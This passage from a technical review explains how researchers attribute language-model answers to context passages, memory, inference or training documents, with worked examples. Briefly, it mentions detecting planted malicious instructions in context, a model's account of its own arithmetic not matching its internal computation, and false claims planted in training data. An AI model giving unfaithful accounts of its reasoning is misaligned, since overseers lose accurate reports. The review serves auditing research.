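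Σ (g − ĝ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The second term penalises every non-zero score, so only sentences with a clear effect keep a non-zero score. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reuses the procedure and justifies this penalty by saying that a model often relies on only a few sources for a given piece of text.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on news summaries and two kinds of question answering. They deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. It fell at least as much as when they chose sentences by attention weights, by similarity in meaning or by deleting one sentence at a time. The method did especially well at finding malicious instructions planted in the context. According to the paper's appendix, it ranked the planted text first in 85 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the attack. The main text gives a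 figure above 95 per cent, which doesn't hold for the smaller of the two models. In this test, nothing in the model's memory would have led it to the attacker's chosen output.

*AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as an approximation to leaving out one source at a time, but ContextCite gives different and better results for repeated facts. Suppose the context contains two copies of a fact that the model doesn't know, and having at least one copy raises the log odds of the right answer by G. Leaving out either copy alone changes nothing, so each scores zero. ContextCite deletes sources at random, so the other copy is missing half of the time, and in those runs the copy being scored raises the log odds by G. Its average effect is therefore G/2, which is its score before the LASSO penalty. With m copies, each scores G/2ᵐ⁻¹ before the penalty. With six copies, each would score only G/32, which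 the penalty could easily reduce to zero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the method to become unreliable when many sources contain the same information. They suggest setting aside a few of the random subsets and checking whether the fitted formula predicts the results for those subsets.

One of their randomly chosen examples shows how ambiguous a low score can be. Llama-3-8B was given a Wikipedia article and asked which party Sir Robert Askin, an Australian politician, represented. It correctly answered the Liberal Party of Australia. The highest score for any sentence was 0.0391, so including that sentence raised the odds of the answer by about 4 per cent. In another example, a sentence that named a musician's album scored 1.82, so including it raised the odds about sixfold. The scores in the Askin example may be low because Llama already knew his party. But an article about a politician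 probably mentions his party many times, and that alone could have brought all the scores close to zero.

The model's memory acts like another copy of the fact, except that the auditor can't delete it. If memory is strong enough to determine the log odds by itself, a passage that states the same fact will get a ContextCite score of zero in every set of runs. A high score is still good evidence that a passage contributed.

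The answer can also contain a copy of the fact. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the first sentence. ContextCite deletes parts of the context but leaves that sentence in place, so the age may appear to have no source in the context even though the birth year came from a document.

### The smallest passage that is enough

ContextCite estimates what each passage adds, while another approach looks for the least text that would have been enough to produce the answer. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) developed BLIP, a tool for people who have to check a model's answers against long documents. They worked with journalists who use models to extract the names of police officers from records on the use of force. One record is 35 pages long, and a journalist would rather check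 a few sentences than the whole document.

BLIP looks for a part of the text that leads the same model to give an equivalent answer to the same question. It stops when deleting any one of the remaining sentences would change the answer. The search has two phases:

1. **Pruning.** BLIP cuts the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by their relevance to the question and answer. It gives the model the best block, then the best two, and so on, until the model reproduces the answer. If this takes too long, it switches to a binary search for the number of blocks needed.
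2. **Refining.** BLIP deletes sentences from these blocks, starting at the end. If the answer survives a deletion, it tries to delete two more sentences, then four. If the answer changes, it restores the sentences and goes back to deleting one at a time. It repeats the whole pass until it can delete nothing more.

On five sets of questions about scientific papers, Wikipedia pages, contracts and medical texts, the recommended version of BLIP reduced the text to between 3 and 12 per cent of its original length. The search used only 1.1 to 1.4 times the resources needed to answer the question once. The selected text always reproduced the answer, but the procedure guarantees that, so it isn't independent evidence that BLIP found the right sentences. Better evidence comes from two sets of questions about tables, where the correct rows were known. BLIP's selection always included the correct rows,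 and it contained nothing else in 96 to 100 per cent of cases.

A text can lead a model to the same answer without supporting that answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about the year in which a scientific paper appeared. Two parts of the paper state the year, but the model also answers correctly when given only a reference-list entry for a different paper that happens to be from the same year. For this reason, BLIP can offer several alternative selections, but a person has to decide which of them support the answer. Such coincidences should be more common with yes-or-no questions, which made up 71 per cent of the questions about contracts. If a model tends to answer "no" when it finds nothing relevant, almost any sentence will lead to a "no".

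The capital of France is an extreme case of this problem. The model answers "Paris" without any text, so BLIP's deletion rule, followed literally, would remove the whole passage and return nothing. That empty result would show that memory was enough, which the simple deletion test had already shown. A version of the rule that had to keep at least one sentence could return any sentence in the document.

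### Necessary, sufficient and used

ContextCite and BLIP test different properties. A passage is *necessary* if the answer changes without it, and *sufficient* if the model gives the same answer with no other text. Neither property shows whether the model *used* the passage, meaning that the answer's content came from it in the original run. The table shows what an auditor would see in four cases.

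| Case | Answer without the passage | Answer with only the passage | Did the model use the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure fact, stated once | Changes | Same | Yes |
| Obscure fact, stated in two passages | Same | Same | Perhaps. It may have used the other one |
| Well-known fact, and the model reads the passage | Same | Same | Yes |
| Well-known fact, and the model ignores the passage | Same | Same | No |

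The test results differ only in the top row. An auditor can identify the repeated fact by deleting both passages, because the model then stops giving the answer. With a well-known fact, the model still gives the answer after the text is deleted. A fall in the answer's log odds would suggest that the model had read the passage, but the auditor learns nothing if they stay the same. Calling the passage "sufficient" also means less for a well-known fact, because memory is present in every run and the auditor never sees what the passage could do alone.

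### Comparing hidden states with and without the document

When the output shows no difference, there may still be one inside the model. *The Attribution Blind Spot*, mentioned earlier, looks for it by running the model with and without a passage. At each selected layer, the researchers take the hidden state of the prompt's last token from both runs and compute

s = (h_with − h_without)·v

The researchers used a sample of 100 passages to find v, the direction along which these differences vary most. Each layer gives one number, and a simple classifier uses the numbers from 10 to 23 layers, depending on the model, to predict whether the passage was in the model's training data.

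The passages came from WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia extracts divided into "seen" and "unseen" text. On nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. The researchers compared it with methods that measure how well the model predicts a passage, assuming that it should predict text from its training better. The best of these methods scored between 0.55 and 0.60, a little better than guessing.

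That comparison makes the two-run method look more valuable than it is. A classifier that used only the final hidden state from a single run on the passage had an average AUC of 0.76, against 0.84 for the full method, and it outperformed the full method on both Llama models. The exact scores are also uncertain. For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports an AUC of 0.78 in its main results and 0.96 in later comparisons on the same data set. A variant that used the "seen" and "unseen" labels to choose v scored 0.97 to 0.98, but those scores are probably inflated because the 250 test passages included the 100 used to choose v.

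Even a perfect score would show only that a document was probably in the training data, not which source produced a particular answer, as the researchers stress. But they claim too much when they call membership in the training data a necessary condition for attributing an answer to memory, because a model can learn the same fact from other documents. For example, an article written this morning can't have been in the training data of a model released last year, but if it mentions that Paris is the capital of France, the model can still answer from memory. The researchers acknowledge this in the paper's appendix, where they note that an unseen document may resemble text the model has seen. Conversely, a model may have trained on an obscure page and retained nothing from it, so membership doesn't show that the model remembers the fact the auditor is asking about.

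### Could the dates explain the signal?

There is also reason to doubt that the classifier detects membership in the training data. According to the paper, the "seen" passages come from Wikipedia before 20 March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after 1 February 2018. Later passages mention later years, people and events, so a classifier could separate the groups by picking up the model's response to these clues, regardless of which passages the model had trained on.

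The labels may be wrong. All nine models came out in 2024, when companies would normally have trained on Wikipedia pages from 2018 and later. If the models trained on both groups of pages, the classifier can't be separating seen text from unseen text, which would also explain why the methods based on predictability did so badly. The signal might still be related to training, since older pages have had more time to spread across the web and their content may appear more often in the training data. But it would then measure how much exposure a model had to the content, and the auditor would still need to separate that from the effect of the dates.

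The researchers ran several checks, but none deals with this problem. They matched each seen passage with the unseen passage closest to it in topic, and the AUC changed by no more than 0.06 in the three models they tested. But two passages about elections can refer to different decades. Shuffling the labels brought the AUC down to about 0.5, which shows that the classifier wasn't merely fitting noise, but shuffling destroys any link with dates as well as any link with membership. The method also scored 0.84 to 0.97 on extracts from books, but the two groups there came from different books, which may differ in date or style. A better check would be to train a classifier on the words of the passages alone, as Boer and colleagues did with their own passages. If it could separate the groups without any access to the model, the AUC of 0.95 would be much weaker evidence that the method detects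 membership.

On another data set, MIMIR, the method failed, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.55. The researchers say this is because MIMIR's seen and unseen documents come from different collections, so membership can't be separated from the type of document. But a difference in type should make the two groups easier to tell apart, so a classifier that exploited it would score well for the wrong reason rather than fall to chance. The failure would make more sense if MIMIR's groups were closely matched, because a method that relied on dates would then have no difference to detect, or if MIMIR's labels were wrong for these particular models. Either explanation would cast doubt on the WikiMIA result.

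The researchers also intervened on the model by adding random noise to blocks of layers and measuring how far the classifier's AUC fell. In Llama-3.1-8B, strong noise in the last seven layers lowered it by only 0.021, while noise in the first eight layers lowered it by about 0.4. These results help locate the signal the classifier uses, but they don't show whether an answer came from memory. To test that, the researchers would have had to measure what happened to the answer.

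### Is there always a single source?

Suppose two children throw stones at a bottle. One stone arrives first and breaks it, and the other passes through the empty space a moment later. The second stone would have broken the bottle if the first had not been thrown, but the first stone still caused the break. If both stones had struck at the same instant, each hard enough to break the glass, it would make no sense to ask which one did it. To tell these two cases apart, we have to watch the stones rather than look at the broken glass afterward.

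Overdetermined answers can differ in the same way. If the attention heads that could have copied "Paris" from the passage contributed nothing, then the answer came from memory in that run, even though the passage would have been sufficient. If both routes contributed, as they seemed to in Yu and colleagues' experiments with capital cities, the auditor can only ask how much each one added. Which case applies depends on the model's internal computation, so the auditor has to intervene there to find out.

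The best test would introduce a conflict so late that the model could not change how it had read the passage. It would combine activation patching with the retrieval heads described earlier:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the attention weights of the retrieval heads.
2. Run it on the same prompt with "Lyon" in place of "Paris" in the passage, and save the hidden states of "Lyon".
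3. Run the original prompt again with those attention weights held fixed. At the end of the prompt, let the retrieval heads read the saved hidden states of "Lyon" where they would have read those of "Paris".
4. Measure how far the logit of "Lyon" rises relative to that of "Paris".

If the heads were reading the passage in the original run, the swap will push the model towards "Lyon", even if "Paris" remains the answer. If they were not, it will have almost no effect. The swap is better than rewriting the passage because the heads attend exactly as they did in the original run. It also avoids a problem with ablation, where other heads may take over when a researcher switches some off. The auditor would first have to validate the test on obscure facts, where the passage is the only possible source and the swap should change the answer. Swapping the inputs of random heads should have much less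 effect.

None of the experiments described so far applies this test to a fact that the model also knows. The test would cover only the heads that the auditor has identified, and later layers could still react to the mismatch between "Lyon" and the remembered answer. It would also miss a passage that helped the model remember. A paragraph about French government might strengthen recall of "Paris" without any head copying the word. Deleting the paragraph would then lower the log odds, even though the content of the answer came from memory.

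Memory's contribution is harder to measure. Replacing "France" with "Italy" in the question would change what the model recalls, but also which part of the passage the heads look for. Training a second model without the fact, as O'Brien and colleagues did for a whole subject, would show what a model can do with the passage alone, but not what the original model did when it had both the passage and the memory.

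Even if both sources were measured well, their shares would depend on the scale. In the example at the start of this section, the passage added 5 of the 11 units of log odds, or 45 per cent. On the probability scale, either source alone raises "Paris" from 0.5 to more than 0.99, and whichever comes second adds almost nothing. Each source's average contribution over the two possible orders, known as its *Shapley value*, is then about half of the total increase. Both calculations are correct, so an auditor who reports that a passage was "45 per cent responsible" for an answer also has to give the scale.

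## Can a remembered fact be told from one the model worked out?

Suppose a model given no documents completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The content must have come from training, but the model may have produced the answer in several ways. It may have recalled that Dallas is in Texas and then that Austin is the capital of Texas. Dallas and Austin may also have appeared together so often in the training text that the model links them directly. Or it may have guessed, since Austin is a well-known Texan city.

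Telling a remembered fact from an inferred one is harder than telling whether an answer came from the context. A researcher can delete a passage from the context, but nobody has a clean way to delete a model's knowledge that Dallas is in Texas. A model that works out the answer also has to recall two facts to do so, so the components that enrich a subject and extract an attribute from it should be active whether the model stored the answer or derived it. And if people often state a conclusion, the model may both have stored it and be able to derive it.

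### Building an attribution graph

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used *attribution graphs*, which are diagrams of the steps from one prompt to one output token. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, sets out the method:

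1. **Train a substitute for the feed-forward layers.** Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the feed-forward layers using *features*, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often responds to one recognisable idea, such as Texas. The substitute for Haiku had 30 million features.
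2. **Fit it to one prompt.** They copy the attention weights from the model's own run and hold them fixed. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the original, they add an error term to make up the difference. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt.
3. **Calculate the connections.** Each active feature adds some amount to the features after it.
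4. **Prune.** They remove the features and connections with little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes in the graph tenfold and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains.
5. **Label.** A researcher looks at the texts that activate each remaining feature, gives it a name and groups it with similar ones.
6. **Test.** The researchers suppress or activate groups of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

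The strength of the connection in step 3 from feature s to feature t is

A = aₛ w

where aₛ is how active s is and w is the weight of the path from s to t. The total input to t is the sum of its incoming connections. If "Texas" has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", it contributes 2. If "say a capital" contributes another 3, the input is 5, and Texas supplied 40 per cent of it. (These numbers are invented.)

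The sum is exact for the corrected substitute, but the original model may reach the same output in another way. Without the corrections, Ameisen and colleagues' largest substitute for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the model for only 50 per cent of prompts, after they excluded prompts that the model got wrong or found very easy. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the attention heads moved it.

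### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, Dallas features activate Texas features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Together these activate a "say Austin" feature. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

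In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

That the model named the capital of California is good evidence that it has a step that takes a state and returns its capital, and that "Texas" is normally the input to that step. An intervention this strong might have disrupted the model's normal processing, as with the steering experiments on authority described earlier, but a disrupted model would be unlikely to name the capital of California. Swapping in places that were not American states sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit the step less well.

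The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas, so the model used both routes at once. Suppose the chain through Texas adds 5 to the logit of "Austin" and the shortcut adds 2. After the swap, the chain adds 5 to "Sacramento" and the shortcut still adds 2 to "Austin", so "Sacramento" wins, as it would if the shortcut added 4. A successful swap therefore shows that the chain was the stronger route, but not by how much. A failed swap might mean only that the shortcut was stronger.

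The same method can trace an inference that starts from the prompt. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain under the ribs on her right side and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which would point to a gallbladder or bile duct problem. The model had combined the details in the prompt with medical knowledge from memory to reach an answer that neither contained by itself.

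These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model did. They warn that an audit with these methods could easily miss the computation that matters for safety. A graph with a tested intermediate step is evidence that the model derived its answer. If a graph shows no such step, that is only weak evidence that the model had stored the answer, because the step may be in features or attention patterns that the method misses.

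### Is arithmetic memory or reasoning?

Even simple addition seems to mix recall with calculation. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, two groups of features work in parallel. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other finds the last digit using what amounts to a stored entry in an addition table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The two results combine to give 95.

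When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for that exchange showed the same two groups of features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Its own account therefore can't be used to find out whether it calculated the answer or recalled it.

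So Haiku relied on a smaller stored fact and didn't need to have stored "36 + 59 = 95". The same addition feature was active when the model had to predict the year, 1995, in a citation of an article from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The graph included the feature for adding a 6 and a 9, along with features for journals founded around 1960. The year before the first volume would be 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the addition feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had therefore worked out the year at least partly from the volume number, although a reader would assume that it had either remembered the year or made it up.

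Evidence from the weights also puts arithmetic close to memory. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo and colleagues tried to separate the weights that serve memorisation from those that serve general skills. They used *curvature*, which measures how sharply the model's loss rises when someone changes its weights slightly. If a change of size δ in some combination of weights raises the loss by about

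½cδ²

then c is the curvature for that combination. Suppose one memorised passage depends heavily on a combination that nothing else uses. Its curvature might be 100 on that passage and 0 on 999 others, for an average of 0.1. A combination that helps with grammar everywhere might have a curvature of 1 on all 1,000 passages, for an average of 1. Removing the combinations with the lowest averages should therefore erase memorised passages and spare general skills.

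It largely did. The edited models recited much less memorised text, and they could still reason logically and answer questions from a passage in the prompt. But they got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a passage. Merullo and colleagues propose that both tasks depend on specialised directions in the weights, whether or not the model has memorised the particular example. That fits Haiku's addition table, although these were different models. The losses also limit the method as a test of where an answer came from, because an auditor who compared a model's answers before and after the edit would find that it had lost both many remembered facts and many calculated sums.

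### Recall or guess?

A model can also give a right answer without having stored it or derived it. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), by Saynova and colleagues, gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored her birthplace, or it may have produced "Sweden" because her name sounds Swedish. Most studies of recall count both cases as recalled facts, because they only check that the answer is correct.

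Saynova and colleagues sorted prompts into four groups: exact recall, rules of thumb such as the one about names, guesses, and text completion that involves no fact. Using causal tracing, they found that the middle feed-forward layers were important for exact recall, as Meng and colleagues had found. The late feed-forward layers at the last token mattered more for rules of thumb and guesses.

When the researchers mixed the groups, the average could reflect only the group with the strongest effect. Suppose 30 of 100 correct answers are exact recall and the other 70 are guesses. If restoring a middle layer raises the probability of the recalled answers by 0.30 and of the guesses by 0.02, the average increase is 0.104, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the recalled answers. A researcher who saw only the average would conclude that the middle layers produce the answers, which is false for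 most of them. Such averages can describe how recall works when it happens, but they don't show whether it happened in a particular answer.

Haiku has features for familiar people and known answers, which might seem to distinguish remembered facts from ones the model worked out. Lindsey and colleagues found that these features suppress a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default when the model is acting as an assistant. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no definite record of a sports figure of that name, but for Michael Jordan it answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

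It would be risky for an auditor to use the "known answer" features to separate recalled facts from guesses, as the researchers' own example of a natural error shows. They asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The features had responded to a familiar name. The model had learned who Karpathy was and what he worked on, but not the title of a paper he had written.

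This account of the mechanism is also incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most of the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

### Combining facts without writing the steps down

One example about Dallas can't show how often models combine facts internally. Researchers have tested this by asking models *two-hop* questions, which require using one fact to find another, and having them answer without writing out any reasoning.

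A correct answer to a multi-step question doesn't show that the model worked through the steps. One question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, but a model that simply associates an American actress with the United States would also answer correctly. Test writers can reduce this problem by dropping questions whose answers often appear near the person's name in training text. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, reports that performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed direct shortcuts. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because questions whose answers rarely appear near the name may also be about more obscure facts.

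The first internal evidence was mixed. Experiments in 2024 found substantial evidence that models recalled the intermediate fact, but only moderate evidence that they used it. Larger models were better at recalling the fact but no better at using it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites 2024 work by Biran and colleagues, which found that higher layers often fail to use an intermediate fact that the model has correctly retrieved. This is probably because the model retrieves the fact too late. Information passes through the layers once for each token, so if "Texas" appears only after the layers that could supply state capitals, those layers can't use it. If the model writes "Texas" down, the word goes back in at the first layer and becomes available to all of them. However, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether successive steps match successive layers at all.

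*Think Fast* (2026) reports that the best current models can reliably track data over five or six lookups without writing anything down. Following a chain of lookups isn't necessarily the same as recalling a chain of facts, however. On the multi-hop questions in *Omanic* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 chose the right option 62 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 77 per cent when it reasoned in writing first. The score for direct answers doesn't show how many of the correct ones the model derived and how many it had stored or guessed.

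Invented facts make it possible to rule out recall, because a model can't have stored a conclusion about them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about made-up people. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they had learned in ordinary training. The successes are very strong evidence that the models inferred the answers internally. The failures are harder to interpret, because facts learned by fine-tuning may behave differently from other facts.

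Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found that models can state a newly taught fact but often fail to reason from it. Shi taught three models with 7 or 8 billion weights new facts about real people, for instance that a person was now a citizen of Japan. The models could state the new fact 97 to 100 per cent of the time. They were right only about 30 per cent of the time when a question required that fact as an intermediate step, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. With their original facts, they had answered 51 to 54 per cent of the same multi-step questions correctly.

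Shi then looked at the hidden state at the end of the phrase that stands for the country. After fine-tuning, it still resembled the old country more than Japan in most cases. Shi replaced it with the hidden state the original model produces when reading "This is about Japan". On a sentence-completion version of the test, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28 per cent, depending on how Shi had taught the facts, to 54–55 per cent. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent. The models could still do the second step, but fine-tuning had taught them to produce the word "Japan" without changing the hidden state that step uses.

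This undermines the test of editing a premise to see whether the conclusion changes, at least when the premise is in memory. The conclusion can stay the same even when the model is able to make the inference. For example, an auditor might fine-tune a model to state that Dallas is in California. If the model still gave "Austin" as the capital of the state containing Dallas, that wouldn't show that it had stored the answer whole. Of the chains that Shi's two Qwen models could complete with their original facts, they could still complete only 37 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning of one link. Some of the original answers may have been stored conclusions, which would lower the figure.

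Swapping the intermediate representation, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California, is a better test because it changes what the next step uses. Shi also got much better results by adding a training objective term that pulls the phrase's hidden state towards the model's own representation of the new country. Accuracy on the two-hop questions rose to between 62 and 71 per cent, higher than the models had scored with their original facts.

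### Reasoning about a familiar text

Memory can also affect an inference when the prompt contains all the premises. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo space programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each text by replacing the names, dates and other numbers, using rules to keep events in order and make figures still add up to their totals. A model that relies only on the text should do equally well on the original and fictitious versions.

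All nine models tested did worse on the fictitious texts. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 15.7 per cent, comes from one small model on one type of question. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 95.7 per cent overall on the real texts and 92.3 per cent on the fictitious ones, which means it made nearly 1.8 times as many errors on the fictitious texts.

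Only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of the wrong answers to reasoning questions about the fictitious texts matched the real answer. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that the errors don't come mainly from models skipping the reasoning and recalling the real answer, and that familiarity affects reasoning in some less direct way.

The check is good evidence about the errors it covers, but it can't show how the models answered the questions about the real texts. An article about an invented space programme contains few cues to Apollo, so a model would rarely give Apollo's dates even if it had relied on memory for the original article. Half-altered articles would be a better test for remembered answers, because they keep some familiar names that could prompt them. When the researchers varied the share of replaced names and numbers in some models' tests, accuracy fell as the share approached one half and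 then partly recovered, which suggests that mixing true and false details itself causes errors.

Accuracy also fell on questions whose answers appear word for word in the text, when the fictitious version changed those answers. The average fall across the nine models was 5.5 points, compared with 7.2 for the reasoning questions. Models may find invented names and altered numbers harder to read and copy, or they may have recalled some of the real answers to both kinds of question. Only three of the nine models showed a clear fall on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same in the fictitious version.

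Written reasoning made the model more accurate but no less dependent on familiar material. A version of OLMo-3-7B trained to reason in writing beat the ordinary version by 15.0 points on reasoning questions about the real texts and by 12.6 points on those about the fictitious ones, so the gap between the two kinds of text remained.

### Facts that no document states

The inferred answers discussed so far are ones the model works out while answering, but a model can also infer facts during training. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then state that the city was Paris and use that fact to answer further questions, without examples in the prompt or written reasoning. In other experiments, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin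 was biased, and models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition.

The answer "Paris" could then be either remembered or inferred. Training may have adjusted the weights until the code for the unnamed city worked much like the word "Paris", in which case the model recalls the identity as it would any other fact. Or the weights may hold only the distances, and the model may work out the city each time someone asks. The experiment's success is consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher could look for a representation of Paris at the city's code name, before the question is asked, and test it with a swap.

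The result also matters for filtering hazardous knowledge out of training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, because it shows that a model can piece together a fact that none of its documents states. It doesn't show that a model is likely to piece together a long and difficult procedure. Treutlein and colleagues found this kind of inference unreliable, especially when small models had to learn complex structures, and identifying a city from its distances to other cities is far easier than designing a weapon.

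### Which distinctions are sharp?

A successful test can establish that a model used a particular intermediate fact. If replacing Texas with California changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the answer depended on the state. Researchers can also clearly separate answers that a model could have stored whole from those it couldn't, provided that they invented the facts and controlled the training text. Outsiders usually can't do this for a commercial model and a well-known fact.

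A model can partly recall an answer and partly work it out, because a chain of recalled facts and a stored association can support the same word in the same run. The distinction between recall and reasoning also depends on how closely one looks. Adding 36 and 59 is a calculation, but part of it uses a stored table, and each link from Dallas to Austin is a remembered fact. Recall can also be mixed with guesswork. A model that only faintly remembers Astrid Lindgren's biography may answer "Sweden" partly because her name sounds Swedish.

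An auditor can avoid some of this difficulty by asking which facts the answer depends on. If a model advises that two drugs are safe together, whether the advice would change with the model's information about one of the drugs matters more than whether "inferred" is the right label. The auditor can test this by swapping the model's internal representation of that information for a different one. A change in the advice would show that it depends on the information. If the advice stayed the same, the auditor still couldn't tell whether the model had stored the conclusion or the swap had missed the relevant representation.

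## Can a remembered fact be traced to the documents it was learned from?

Suppose an auditor has established that a model recalled "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. The model must have learned this from its training text, but the auditor still doesn't know which documents it came from. Hardly anyone needs to know that for a harmless fact. But if the model recalls a false claim that someone planted about a medicine, the developer will want to find the page it came from and check what else that person planted.

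Retraining the model without each document in turn would cost far too much, so training-data attribution methods try to predict from the finished model what the retraining would show. (A developer could instead train a model to name its own sources, as *DebugLM* (2026) proposes, but that doesn't help with models that already exist.)

### How influence functions work

*Influence functions*, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017, start from a smaller change than deleting a document. They estimate how an output would change if one document counted slightly more, or slightly less, in training. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a document z on a question and answer q as

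I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L(z) is the model's loss on the document, and L(q) is its loss on the answer, which is low when the model gives "Warsaw" a high probability. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(z), the *gradient*, lists how fast the document's loss rises as each weight increases. Training on the document pushes the weights the opposite way.
- H⁻¹ converts that push into the distance the weights would actually move. H, the *Hessian*, is a table of curvatures, the quantity that Merullo and colleagues used to separate memorised text from general skills. Where curvature is high, moving the weights would spoil the model's predictions on other text, so they move less.
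- ∇L(q) converts the movement of the weights into a change in the loss on the answer.

A positive score means that giving the document more weight would make the answer more likely. Some papers use the opposite sign.

In an example with invented numbers, a model has only two weights, and its training text includes an encyclopedia article and a news report.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
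| Gradient for the answer | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for the article | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient for the news report | 0 | 2 |
| Curvature | 4 | 1 |

If the article counts for 0.01 more in training, the first weight moves by 0.01 × 3/4 = 0.0075, and the loss on the answer falls by the same amount. If the news report counts for 0.01 more, the second weight moves by 0.01 × 2/1 = 0.02, and the loss falls by 0.02. Dividing each fall in loss by 0.01 gives influence scores of 0.75 for the article and 2 for the news report. Ignoring the curvature would give scores of 3 and 2, which would wrongly rank the article as more influential.

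H is too large to calculate for a real model. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply the method to large language models, using an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds the layer's curvature from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller tables have a million each. TrackStar, which needs less compute, estimates curvature from compressed gradients. The methods that need the least compute compare the gradients directly, as if every curvature were 1.

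The formula has weaknesses that better approximations wouldn't fix. It assumes the model was trained until no small change to its weights would lower the loss, but developers rarely train language models that far. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the usual corrections for this also change what the formula estimates. Even the exact effect of removing one document would be an unreliable guide to where a fact came from, because a second training run would differ somewhat from the first anyway, and one document matters little if thousands of others contain the same fact.

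*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers filtered or reweighted the training data. Checking the estimates also takes a lot of computing. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applied influence functions to grammar, retraining to validate the estimates took about 5,700 hours of processor time.

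### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

Early research on tracing facts avoided most of this work by testing cases where the correct source sentences were already known. In *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on sentences stating facts it hadn't already learned, then checked whether attribution methods could find the sentences that stated a particular fact. Sindlinger and colleagues recount that BM25, a search formula from the 1990s, did better than both a gradient method and a comparison of internal representations.

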